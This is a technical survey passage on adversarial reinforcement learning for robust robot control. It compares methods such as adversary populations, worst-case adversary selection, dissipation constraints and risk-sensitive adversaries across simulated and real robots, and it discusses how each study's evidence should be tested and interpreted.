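The return at the end of adversarial training depends on both players, so it is a poor measure of how robust the protagonist is. A high return may mean that the protagonist is strong or that its adversary is weak. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a low return may mean that the protagonist faced a strong adversary or that it never learned the task. According to *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, the adversary in a zero-sum game may stop improving, and the protagonist then overfits to it.

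### Attacking a frozen policy

A better measure of a finished protagonist $\mu$ is its worst-case return, $\min_\nu v(\mu,\nu)$. Nobody can try every adversary, but any adversaries $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n$ that a tester does try give an upper bound:

$$\min_{\nu} v(\mu,\nu) \;\le\; \min_{i}\, v(\mu,\nu_i).$$

The training return bounds the worst-case return of the protagonist $\mu$ from above, but it uses only one adversary, which $\mu$ has already learned to handle. Testing $\mu$ against adversaries from other training runs can tighten the bound, and this swap test takes little compute because those adversaries already exist. However, they were trained against other protagonists, so they may not exploit $\mu$'s weak points.

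A more demanding test is to freeze the protagonist and train a new adversary against it, as Littman did with his soccer programs. The protagonist's exploitability is the return it loses to the new adversary. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the extra samples and computation needed to train the new adversary are impractical for some applications.

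Low exploitability isn't enough by itself, because an adversary can do little to worsen a policy that already does nothing useful. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) trained simulated cars to race each other. Cars trained with TD3 appeared to converge by the exploitability measure, but often drove in loops without making progress along the track.

The new adversary's training is also imperfect and may produce a weak strategy, so even this test gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return. Suppose a protagonist normally earns 1,000. If a new adversary cuts this to 300, the worst-case return is at most 300. If the return stays at 950, the test can't distinguish a robust protagonist from a poor attack.

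The bound can be very loose. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) attacked each policy with 2,328 learned adversaries, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Their adversaries altered the robot's observations instead of pushing it, but the difficulty of finding the worst one is the same. On the walker, one defense earned 4,701 against the strongest of 600 adversaries of one type, but 1,624 against the strongest of 432 of another type. A tester who tried only the first type would have overestimated the worst-case reward almost threefold.

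Andam and colleagues also tried 432 training settings for one type of attack against six defenses and picked out the most damaging 5% for each defense. These sets overlapped little. An attack tuned against one defense may therefore make another look robust only because the settings don't suit it. Tuning the attack separately for every defense takes a lot of computation, and testing the six defenses took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot.

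A fair comparison also needs an attack on the policy that trained without an adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* trained new adversaries against five adversarial methods but tested plain soft actor-critic without one, on the grounds that this method has no adversary. However, a tester can train an adversary against any frozen policy. Without that test, the results are enough to rank the adversarial methods but don't show whether any of them made the policy less exploitable.

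### The swap test

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether training against one adversary is enough. They used Tessler and colleagues' noisy-action design, limiting the protagonist's actions to between $-1$ and $1$ and the adversary's to between $-0.25$ and $0.25$ before adding them. If they had limited the sum instead, a protagonist that always used full power could have cancelled any push from the adversary in the same direction.

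Both players learned with PPO and updated at the end of each round from the same batch of episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues trained with no adversary, one, three or five, using ten random seeds for each. When there were several adversaries, they drew one at random at the start of every episode, and each adversary learned only from its own episodes. Every case used the same total number of simulator steps.

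Each protagonist then faced the adversaries from the other nine seeds. Protagonists that had trained with one adversary got high returns against their own opponent and very low returns against the others. All these adversaries had the same limit on their actions, so a maximin policy would have got at least its guaranteed return against each. The protagonists with high training returns were therefore far from the maximin policy.

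Protagonists trained with three adversaries did well against the adversaries from every seed. This comparison slightly favors them, because each result averages over a seed's three adversaries, which can hide a single damaging one. The three adversaries might also have been weaker, since each had about a third of the training data. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the improvement was real, because the same policies also performed better when the physics changed.

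### Changed masses and friction

Vinitsky and colleagues ran those tests under two sets of conditions. They chose the training settings using a validation set, which varied the torso's mass and the overall friction over a grid. The test set contained eight new combinations for each robot, in which some body parts or the floor had the highest friction in the range and the rest had the lowest. They also trained a domain randomization policy on the validation set's ranges of mass and friction, which should have given it an advantage on that set.

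| Robot and conditions | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, test | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, test | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
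| Ant, test | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training with one adversary made almost no difference on the half-cheetah. On the hopper, it lowered the validation average by 7% but nearly doubled the test average. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore conclude that a single adversary does not consistently improve robustness, which leaves open that it sometimes helps. Training with three or five adversaries gave better results than training without any in every row, by a wide margin on the hopper and a small one on the ant.

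On the hopper, the policy trained with three adversaries and the one trained with domain randomization had almost equal average rewards across the eight tests, but their worst results were far apart. The policy trained with three adversaries earned between 2,080 and 2,240 in five tests and only about 600 in the other three. Domain randomization earned between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight, so its worst result was about two and a half times as high. Adversarial training is supposed to improve the worst case, and by that measure domain randomization was clearly better on this robot.

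On the half-cheetah, domain randomization did well at low friction but much worse elsewhere, and its validation average was about a third lower than that of plain PPO. Domain randomization had not maximized its own objective, since plain PPO found a policy with a higher average over the same range. An objective that averages over conditions can favor some at the expense of others, but that doesn't explain the low average. Vinitsky and colleagues also attribute the poor result partly to the difficulty of the optimization. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. A designer who uses it has to choose the range well, whereas the adversarial methods didn't need a friction range.

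The hopper's validation result conflicts with the gains Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest the adversary's design explains the conflict, because Pinto and colleagues chose by hand where its forces would act. This is plausible, since a force on the foot can produce motions that the hopper's motors cannot. But the two studies also used different learning algorithms and update schedules, and nobody has varied the adversary's design alone to check.

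### Why would several adversaries help?

When a population contains $n$ adversaries and each episode uses one at random, the protagonist maximizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(\mu,\nu_i).$$

For the protagonist, facing an adversary drawn uniformly from a population of $n$ is the same as facing one opponent that plays a mixed strategy, with probability $1/n$ on each policy. The chosen adversary stays for the whole episode, so it can push hard and persistently from a side the protagonist can't predict in advance. In the wind game, two adversaries blowing from opposite sides would teach the protagonist to stand upright. Larger populations can also approximate unequal mixtures. If the wind comes from one side 63% of the time at equilibrium, a population of three with two adversaries blowing from that side gives 67%.

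However, each adversary lowers only its own term in the average. If all of them found their best reply to $\mu$, every term would equal $\min_\nu v(\mu,\nu)$, and so would the average. The protagonist's maximin policy is therefore the same against a population as against a single adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* proves a similar result for a protagonist that faces the worst member of a group, and concludes that the benefit of using a group must come from the optimization. While the adversaries still differ, the protagonist cannot improve its average by adapting to just one of them.

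Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and noisy gradients to keep the adversaries different, without adding a term for this to the objective. They also rely on the idea that if the protagonist overfits to one adversary, another can easily exploit it. They expect the adversaries to end up identical if the robot has only one way to fail.

"Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations" gives no compelling theoretical explanation for why training against a population of adversaries works. The population may approximate a mixed equilibrium, or having more adversaries may make it likelier that one of them is strong. The paper leaves open whether the benefit would disappear if a single adversary could play a mixed strategy, choosing at random among behaviors, for example by taking a random number as an extra input. If that number stayed fixed for the episode, one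 network could push the agent in one direction in some episodes and in the opposite direction in others. It is also unclear whether these games have the structure that earlier theory uses to explain why populations help in games of skill.

More adversaries aren't always better. On the hopper, the test score rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined as it increased to eleven. The total number of simulator steps was fixed, so each of eleven adversaries got about 9% of the data. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the protagonist may learn to exploit poorly trained adversaries, but they didn't test this explanation by giving larger populations more data.

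### Training against the worst three of ten

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* argues that averaging over a whole population gives too little weight to its most harmful members. Its method keeps ten adversaries and repeats these steps:

1. Measure the protagonist's return against each adversary.
2. Update the three adversaries that lower its return the most, and leave the other seven unchanged.
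3. Measure all ten again, and train the protagonist only against the worst three.

The resulting objective resembles conditional value at risk. The method also needs extra simulator time because it must test every adversary twice per round.

The experiments used TRPO and the force adversaries of the 2017 design. The first number in each cell below is the normalized return without a disturbance, and the second is the return against new adversaries trained on the frozen policy:

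| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Ten, all equally likely | Ten, worst three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 → 0.42 | 0.79 → 0.54 | 0.84 → 0.70 | 0.95 → 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.77 → 0.16 | 0.72 → 0.19 | 0.76 → 0.24 | 0.87 → 0.52 |
| Walker | 0.85 → 0.36 | 0.84 → 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.34 | 0.84 → 0.68 |

Training against one adversary helped somewhat against new ones on the hopper. On the half-cheetah and the walker, policies trained this way did about as badly against a new adversary as policies trained without one. Training against the worst three adversaries gave the highest return under attack on all three robots. On the walker, policies trained against the equally weighted population lost only 0.09 to the new adversaries, the smallest loss in the table, but this was because their undisturbed return was already poor.

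The ranking changed when the researchers replaced TRPO with PPO. Against new adversaries on the hopper, training against one adversary scored 0.88, the worst-three method 0.87 and the equally weighted population only 0.68. The worst-three method still led clearly on the half-cheetah and the walker. The comparison may also be unfair to the equally weighted population, which had ten members, because Vinitsky and colleagues had found that the hopper did best with about three.

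In another hopper experiment, the researchers updated all ten adversaries in each round instead of the worst three. The return against new adversaries fell from 0.84 to 0.63. To the researchers' surprise, the protagonist also failed against the worst of the ten adversaries it had trained with. One possible reason is that unchanged adversaries preserve older attacks. If all ten keep adapting to the current protagonist, they may converge on similar attacks, and the protagonist can forget how to handle the earlier ones.

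The theory behind the method is weaker than its results. The paper's first theorem gives about $1/\epsilon$ as the minimum number of sufficiently different adversaries needed to estimate the worst-case return within $\epsilon$, but the paper states that this many are enough. The true requirement could be far higher. A second theorem covers adversaries drawn at random. If each draw has a 1% chance of landing close enough to the worst adversary, it takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that close, and ten draws give less than a 10% chance. Neither theorem describes the method directly, because its adversaries learn after they are drawn.

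### Fictitious self-play in a driving simulator

Another way to face many adversaries is to remember past ones. In fictitious play, each player learns a best reply to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. If $\bar\nu_k$ is the adversary's average strategy after $k$ rounds and $\nu_{\text{new}}$ is its latest best reply, then

$$\bar\nu_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\nu_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\nu_{\text{new}}.$$

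After 99 rounds, a new attack makes up only 1% of what the protagonist trains against, so training puts little pressure on the protagonist to lose its defenses against older attacks.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, compared fictitious self-play with the alternating scheme of 2017. A simulated car had to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road while an adversary altered its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. In fictitious self-play, each player had two neural networks, one that learned its best reply and one that imitated its past behavior. Ma and colleagues ran both schemes with the usual zero-sum reward and again with a bonus for the adversary when it stayed below full strength.

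They then froze each car's policy and trained a new adversary against it. The car trained without disturbances started with a high reward and no collisions, but its performance fell quickly as the adversary learned. Cars from the alternating scheme earned similarly low rewards. The car trained with both fictitious self-play and the bonus never left the road and kept a reward of around 400.

Ma and colleagues also tested the cars with slower steering and with different distances between the axles. Most of the adversarially trained cars were less safe and less efficient than the ordinary one. Only fictitious self-play with the bonus improved safety, though it slightly reduced reward. Fictitious self-play with the zero-sum reward did poorly, so remembering past adversaries was not enough in this experiment.

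Two features of the design may explain this result. Where fictitious play converges, the average strategy approaches the equilibrium, but Ma and colleagues instead tested the protagonist's latest best reply against new adversaries. Their average networks also output a bell curve, which, as in the wind game, cannot represent a strong, steady push that may come from either side. Karthikeyan and Pant avoid this problem by storing past policies and drawing opponents from the collection.

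### A new attack on a defended policy

A policy trained against a known adversary can also remain just as easy for a new one to beat. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied games between two simulated humanoids. In one, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against many old versions of its opponent. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's total.

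The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal one. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over without contact. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it. Unlike a force on a robot's foot, these attacks work through what the runner sees, but the testing method is the same.

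Tests with simpler opponents would have missed the weakness, because a blocker that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of games.

The runner then trained further, facing either the new blocker or the normal one at random in each game. The new blocker's win rate fell to around 10%, while the normal blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. A runner trained only against the new blocker became equally good at beating it but lost its ability to play against the normal one.

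Finally, they froze the defended runners and repeated the attack. The new blockers won at least as often as the first had against the original runner, but they did it by lying in the way and tripping the runners. Gleave (*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, 2020) takes the change of tactics as a sign that the defended runners were meaningfully more robust, since confusing them no longer worked. Measured by exploitability, however, they had not improved.

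## Does controlling the adversary's strength make training more reliable?

Knocking a robot over is usually easier to learn than keeping it upright. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) give the example of a double pendulum, two hinged poles balanced on a cart. A push on a pole easily brings it down, but balancing it takes constant, precise correction. The adversary therefore learns faster than the protagonist, episodes end early, and the protagonist's data is mostly about falling. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* found this pattern in a simulated walker. In many of the states the walker visited during ordinary adversarial training, its torso was low and tilted and it had almost no forward speed.

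The simplest ways to weaken the adversary are to lower its force limit, let it act less often, or update it less often. A designer has to choose these settings by hand, and the best choice depends on the robot and the stage of training. More recent methods change the adversary's objective so that its strength adjusts during training. Using a population of adversaries or adding noise to parameter updates doesn't change that objective, and the double-loop algorithm keeps the adversary at its best response to the robot's current policy.

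### Limiting the harm per unit of force

Zhai and colleagues build on the H-infinity limit on error relative to disturbance. They use a function $F(s) \ge 0$ that acts like a store of energy, and require that on average

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')] - F(s) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^2\|w\| - \|r\|\right),$$

where $w$ is the disturbance, $r$ is the signal to protect and $g$ is the largest gain allowed. Adding this up over an episode cancels all the values of $F$ except the first and last, which leaves

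$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\|r_t\| \;\le\; g^2\sum_t \mathbb{E}\|w_t\| + 2F(s_0).$$

The total size of $r$ therefore cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the total disturbance, plus a starting allowance. Control theorists call this a dissipation inequality.

Both players receive a penalty for violating it. If $G$ is the protagonist's usual training objective, the protagonist maximizes $G - \alpha\Delta$ and the adversary maximizes $-G - \alpha\Delta$, where

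$$\Delta = F(s') - F(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|r\| - g^2\|w\|\right).$$

The penalty limits the harm the adversary does per unit of force but not the force itself, so a harder push that does the same harm reduces the penalty.

The stability guarantee doesn't apply to the trained policies because the implementation differs from the theory in two ways. In H-infinity control, $r$ is an error that should stay small, but Zhai and colleagues use the reward as $r$, which a running robot should make large. The theorem also requires $F$ to be nonnegative, but their network for $F$ is trained to predict how much better an action is than average, which is negative for many actions. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

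They trained five methods with PPO on four simulated robots, using the same number of simulator steps for each. In the tests, two body parts had between 0.1 and 1.9 times their normal mass, in 100 combinations. A combination counted as a success if the robot failed in fewer than 2% of episodes:

| Robot | PPO alone | Adversarial forces | Noisy actions | Domain randomization | Dissipation constraint |
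|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 59.2 | 72.8 | 71.2 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Double pendulum | 36.3 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 33.3 | 44.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 66.7 | 82.5 | 46.8 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 20.4 | 12.9 | 22.0 | 38.4 |

Training with ordinary adversarial forces beat PPO alone on all four robots, which supports the 2017 claim about changed masses. Adding the dissipation constraint improved results on all four, most clearly on the hopper. Domain randomization did poorly on the double pendulum even though it had trained on the test masses. Zhai and colleagues suggest that random masses sometimes produced a top-heavy pendulum that was very hard to balance.

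They then raised the adversary's force limit in steps from 1.3 to 5.8. On both pendulums, ordinary adversarial training deteriorated quickly beyond a certain limit, while the constrained version tolerated stronger adversaries. The limit hardly mattered on the half-cheetah, which is naturally stable. On the hopper, results for both methods rose and fell irregularly. A forward push is more likely than a backward one to make the hopper fail, so a higher force limit doesn't always produce a more harmful adversary.

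A controller trained in simulation with this method also flew a real quadcopter through two racing gates with payloads of up to 99 grams. Its average error was lower than a conventional controller's in pitch (0.22 versus 0.36) and roll (0.12 versus 0.32), but higher in yaw (0.07 versus 0.05). Zhai and colleagues didn't fly a policy trained with PPO alone or with an unconstrained adversary, so we can't tell from the flights how much the constraint contributed.

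### Dividing cost by disturbance

*Taming the Adversary* also borrows from H-infinity control, but builds the restraint into a ratio. Let $C$ be the discounted total cost of an episode and $W$ the discounted total of the squared disturbance. The protagonist minimizes, and the adversary maximizes,

$$\frac{C}{W} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_k\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \|w_k\|^2\right]}.$$

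Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, and the adversary follows the gradient

$$\frac{\nabla C}{C} - \frac{\nabla W}{W}.$$

The adversary gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance, $W$. Doubling every disturbance quadruples $W$, so the adversary gains only if the cost more than quadruples. The protagonist's gradient keeps its usual direction and changes only in length, so the method affects the protagonist only through the disturbances it encounters.

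The plain ratio of cost $C$ to squared force $W$ can reward the adversary for hardly pushing. Suppose an episode costs 10 without a disturbance and a push of size $w$ adds $5w^2$. The ratio is 15 at $w=1$ but 1,005 at $w=0.1$. The implementation adds 1 to each denominator in the gradient, which is roughly equivalent to using $(C+1)/(W+1)$. In this example, pushing then raises the ratio only if each unit of squared force adds more than 11 to the cost, which is the undisturbed cost plus 1. That threshold falls as the protagonist improves, so the adversary may push weakly early in training and harder later.

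The experiments used DDPG on a simulated single pendulum and double pendulum, with 20 training runs per method. The tests applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. They included a random-force control, which added a fresh Gaussian push at every step to the same pole that the adversary pushed. Lower costs are better:

| Test | Cost-to-disturbance ratio | Ordinary adversary | Random forces |
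|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum, no force | 1.91 | 0.59 | 1.45 |
| Single pendulum, force of 6 | 34.1 | 28.5 | 41.0 |
| Single pendulum, worst masses | 16.7 | 21.9 | 39.2 |
| Double pendulum, force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 | higher than 5.13 |
| Double pendulum, force of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 | higher than 8.01 |

The ratio method made training more reliable on the double pendulum but less reliable on the single pendulum. On the double pendulum, it had the lowest cost at every force. With no force, its cost was 0.08, compared with 0.91 for training with random forces, and it varied much less between runs. On the single pendulum, its cost with no force had a standard deviation of 3.92, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary adversary.

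The random forces also did better than the ordinary adversary in most of the double-pendulum tests, with a lower cost at forces from 0 to 2 and in eight of the nine mass combinations. Their average cost over all nine combinations was 1.28, which is not statistically distinguishable from the ratio method's 0.89. Random forces were thus enough to account for much of the robustness to changed masses on this task. On the single pendulum, however, they did worst of all seven methods at the hardest masses.

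The sizes of the forces may explain part of that reversal. The random pushes had a standard deviation of 3 on both tasks, while the adversary's limit was 2.5 on the single pendulum and 5 on the double, so about 40% of the random pushes on the single pendulum exceeded the adversary's limit. The comparison with the ordinary adversary is also flawed. That method updated its players in alternating blocks of ten episodes, while the ratio method updated both at every step, so some of the difference could come from the update schedule.

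### Restraining the adversary near a fall

A push does different damage to a robot that is walking well and to one that is already falling. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* therefore gives the adversary the reward

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\left(r + R(s)\right), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i \beta_i R_i(s),$$

where $r$ is the protagonist's reward and $R(s)$ measures how close the robot is to failure. For the walker, one of the terms is $\max(0,\,1.2-h)$, which grows as the torso height $h$ drops below 1.2. The others measure tilt and excessive speed. Training also adjusts the weights $\beta_i$.

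Suppose a walker earns 0.8 per step when upright and nothing when it lies on the floor with its torso at a height of 0.3. If $\beta=1$ and only height counts, the adversary receives $-0.8$ per step while the walker is upright and $-0.9$ once it has fallen. The adversary's best strategy is then to disturb the walking without causing a fall. With $\beta=0.5$, the adversary receives $-0.45$ per step once the walker has fallen, so knocking it over is again the better strategy.

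On the walker, training against an adversary with this risk term gave higher and less variable returns than training against one that ignored risk. Reversing the term's sign, so that the adversary pushed harder near a fall, made training much less stable. This comparison is direct evidence that the timing of the disturbance matters.

The second part of the method concerns the critics. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, to avoid overestimating an action. Disturbances can make the critics disagree, and then the lower estimate may be much too low. The paper adds a penalty of

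$$c\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right],$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two estimates, $S$ is their average size and $\delta$ is a small constant. The chosen weight is $c=0.0001$.

At that weight, the penalty can hardly matter. Both critics already learn from the same target through a squared error, which pulls them together. The penalty strengthens this pull by a fraction $c/(2S)$, which is less than a millionth if the estimates are around 80. The reported results also don't vary smoothly with $c$. On the walker, weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 gave returns of 214, 239, 264 and 205, with standard deviations of around 50 over five runs, so chance could explain the pattern.

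The full method did best when the researchers froze each protagonist and trained an adversary against it. The walker scored 300, compared with 258 after ordinary adversarial training, and the half-cheetah scored 310, compared with 268. With five runs per method, the walker's improvement is only about 1.4 times its standard error. On a hopper that had to stand, the standard deviation was about as large as the return. On a cart-pole, both methods scored about 498 out of 500, but the adversary's force limit was only 0.005, compared with 1.0 for the other robots. All four tasks were simulated, and none of the comparison runs used random forces.

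### Tuning the disturbance on a real robot

An adversary that is too strong wastes data in simulation and can break a physical robot. In *LiRA*, Kobayashi (2024) wanted a four-legged robot to learn entirely in the real world. During debugging, an excessive disturbance tipped the robot over and damaged its frame.

The method is model-based. The robot learns to predict the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$, and chooses actions by planning with these predictions. The adversary tries to make the outcome hard to predict, rather than directly trying to lower the reward. Kobayashi trains two linked predictors, one that knows the disturbance $d$ and one that doesn't, and requires

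$$\ln p(s', r \mid s, a, d) - \ln p(s', r \mid s, a) \;\le\; \rho.$$

The left side measures how much the robot loses by not knowing the disturbance. With the chosen tolerance of $\rho=1.5$, the outcome may be at most about 4.5 times as likely under the informed prediction as under the uninformed one. Kobayashi calls this "light robustness" because it allows a limited loss instead of preparing the robot for the worst disturbance.

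Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\lambda \ln p_\theta(s',r\mid s,a) - (1-\lambda)\ln p_\theta(s',r\mid s,a,d) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_\phi \,\|\, \nu_0)\right],$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the predictors and the adversary. The last term pulls the adversary $\nu_\phi$ towards mild random noise $\nu_0$. When the gap between the predictors exceeds $\rho$, the weight $\lambda$ rises towards 1 and this pull dominates. When the gap is small, $\lambda$ falls and the adversary grows stronger.

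Kobayashi first tested the method on a simulated worm robot, where the protagonist drove four joints at the head and the disturbance drove two to four joints at the tail. Training with mild random noise gave the best performance under mild noise but failed under strong disturbances. Fully adversarial training gave steady but low performance. The self-tuning adversary fell between the two and had the best combined score for all three tail lengths, though its lead over fully adversarial training was small with four tail joints. The average $\lambda$ rose from 0.47 with two tail joints to 0.69 with four, so the method restrained the adversary more when the disturbance had more influence.

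The random noise was limited to 20% of the maximum torque, while the adversary could apply all of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether strong random noise would have worked as well as the adversary. Kobayashi also found that Gaussian noise tends to cancel itself out even at a larger scale, and used slowly drifting noise for the harder tests.

The real robot trained for 80 minutes of robot time, which took just under two hours of data collection and more than six hours including computation. The adversary applied virtual horizontal forces of up to 150 newtons, roughly the robot's weight. The forces were mild for the first half of training and grew stronger in the second. By the end, the robot had learned to stand still under small forces and walk in the direction of large ones, and it did the same when a person pulled it. Its return under large forces rose from 682 at 40 minutes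 to 703 at 80 minutes. During those last 40 minutes the robot both practiced more and faced stronger forces, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the adversary.

The automatic tuning worked less well when Kobayashi extended training to 120 minutes. The disturbances became more aggressive and the robot lost its balance more often. The tuning should have restrained the adversary by raising the weight $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ rose too slowly. Kobayashi suspects that the growing store of ordinary experience diluted the few examples of failure.

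### When the adversary is too weak

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, a study that also appeared under the title *Keep on Going*, address the opposite problem, in which a zero-sum adversary stops improving and the protagonist overfits to a weak opponent. Their remedy is to give the adversary a more direct goal than lowering the protagonist's reward. It earns

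$$R_{\text{adv}} = c_1 \mathbf{1}_{\text{fall}} + c_2(\theta_r^2 + \theta_p^2) + c_3(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_4 v_z^2,$$

which rewards falls, sideways and forward tilt, fast rotation and vertical motion. Its full objective is to raise the value of this reward and lower the protagonist's value at the same time, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In addition, the adversary pays a fixed price for every step on which it attacks, which teaches it to choose its moments. On flat ground it left the robot alone, and it attacked just as the robot began to climb stairs.

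The adversary's penalty for attacking needs careful tuning. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the protagonist's performance, but at 10 the adversary attacked so rarely that most of the benefit disappeared. Adversaries that attacked at every step made the robot perform worse when nothing disturbed it.

This study has one of the better random controls. Its domain randomization varied the same quantities as the adversary (sensor readings, terrain maps, actions, and the strength of the motors and their controllers) within the same limits. These are the success rates in simulation, covering both walking over varied terrain and imitating whole-body movements:

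| Training | Random disturbances in the test | Learned attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new attacker for this test. If they reused the one from training, the 95.7% may partly reflect familiarity with it.

The tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoid that problem because they used physical terrain instead of an attacker. Each policy made 20 attempts on each of five terrains: slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. The policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts, and the adversarially trained one in 90. The gap was widest on stairs, where the randomized policy succeeded 9 times and the adversarially trained one 17 times. In a separate test, the adversarially trained robot completed a 48-second dance,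 while the other lost its balance after 26 seconds. Adversarial training started from a trained policy, so extra practice could explain some of the gain unless the randomized policy received as much. Still, this is stronger evidence for learned disturbances than most simulated results, because the study compared them with similar random disturbances and tested both policies on hardware.

### A zero-sum adversary with realistic limits

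Changing the adversary's reward may be unnecessary if the limits on what it can change are realistic. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* keeps the game strictly zero-sum. The adversary alters six aerodynamic coefficients of a simulated small aircraft that must follow a looping path in wind. Flight data determine how far each coefficient can move from its normal value and how fast it can change.

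The random control used the same limits on size and speed. The researchers trained four policies for each condition and flew each one 1,000 times. The adversary in the tests had trained against a separate conventional controller, so none of the policies had met it before. These are the average distances from the path:

| Disturbance in training | After 100 iterations | After 500 iterations |
|---|---|---|
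| Random | 4.76 m | 4.94 m |
| Learned adversary | 5.83 m | 4.21 m |

After 100 iterations, adversarial training gave the worst result, which fits the concern that the adversary hinders early learning. After 500, each of the four adversarially trained policies had a smaller average error than any of the four randomly trained ones. If the two kinds of training were equivalent, that ordering would occur by chance one time in 70. Each adversarial iteration also used a second batch of simulator data to train the adversary. But the randomly trained policies didn't improve between 100 and 500 iterations, so extra data alone probably wouldn't have made them as accurate as the adversarially trained ones.

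The adversary tended to keep the coefficients at their limits, so its disturbances were probably larger on average than random ones within the same limits. A separate adversarially trained policy reached an average error of 2.77 m after 1,000 iterations, which suggests the others had not finished learning. The researchers didn't train a comparison policy on random disturbances for that long.

### Comparing the evidence

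Only some of these studies ran the two checks that matter most here, a random-disturbance control and a new adversary trained against the frozen policy:

| Method | Where tested | Random-disturbance control? | New adversary against the frozen policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissipation constraint | Four simulated robots, real quadcopter | No | No |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | Two simulated pendulums | Yes, but the forces differed in size | No, only constant forces and changed masses |
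| Risk and critic consistency | Four simulated robots | No | Yes, except for plain soft actor-critic |
| Light-robust adversary | Simulated worm, real quadruped | Only with weaker noise | No |
| Critical attacks | Simulated and real humanoid | Yes, with the same kinds and limits | Learned attacker, not stated whether new |
| Limits from flight data | Simulated aircraft | Yes, with the same limits | No, the adversary trained against another controller |

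No method passed both checks. Three had a control that used random disturbances at least roughly comparable to the adversary's, and the papers reported some advantage for learned disturbances in all three cases. But in the pendulum study, random forces still beat the ordinary adversary in most double-pendulum tests, and in the aircraft study the advantage appeared only after long training.

### What a restrained adversary no longer guarantees

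Lowering the adversary's force limit and changing its reward have different drawbacks. With a lower limit, the game is still zero-sum, and its equilibrium gives a maximin policy for a smaller uncertainty set. If the limit drops from 100 newtons to 50, the guarantee covers only pushes of up to 50 newtons.

A changed reward weakens the guarantee even for disturbances within the original limit. Suppose the adversary minimizes the protagonist's return $v(\mu,\nu)$ plus a penalty $c(\mu,\nu)$, as with the risk term. At an equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$, the adversary cannot lower this sum by changing its strategy, so for every other adversary $\nu$,

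$$v(\mu^*,\nu) \;\ge\; v(\mu^*,\nu^*) - \left[c(\mu^*,\nu) - c(\mu^*,\nu^*)\right].$$

For example, suppose the protagonist earns 300 at equilibrium and the penalty is 10. Another adversary that knocks the robot over might incur a penalty of 200. The penalty is 190 higher, so the guarantee against that adversary is only $300 - 190 = 110$. The same calculation applies to the penalty on force in H-infinity control, but there the designer can predict how much the guarantee weakens from the size of the push. With a risk penalty, the guarantee weakens most for disturbances that cause falls, which are the failures a designer most wants to prevent.

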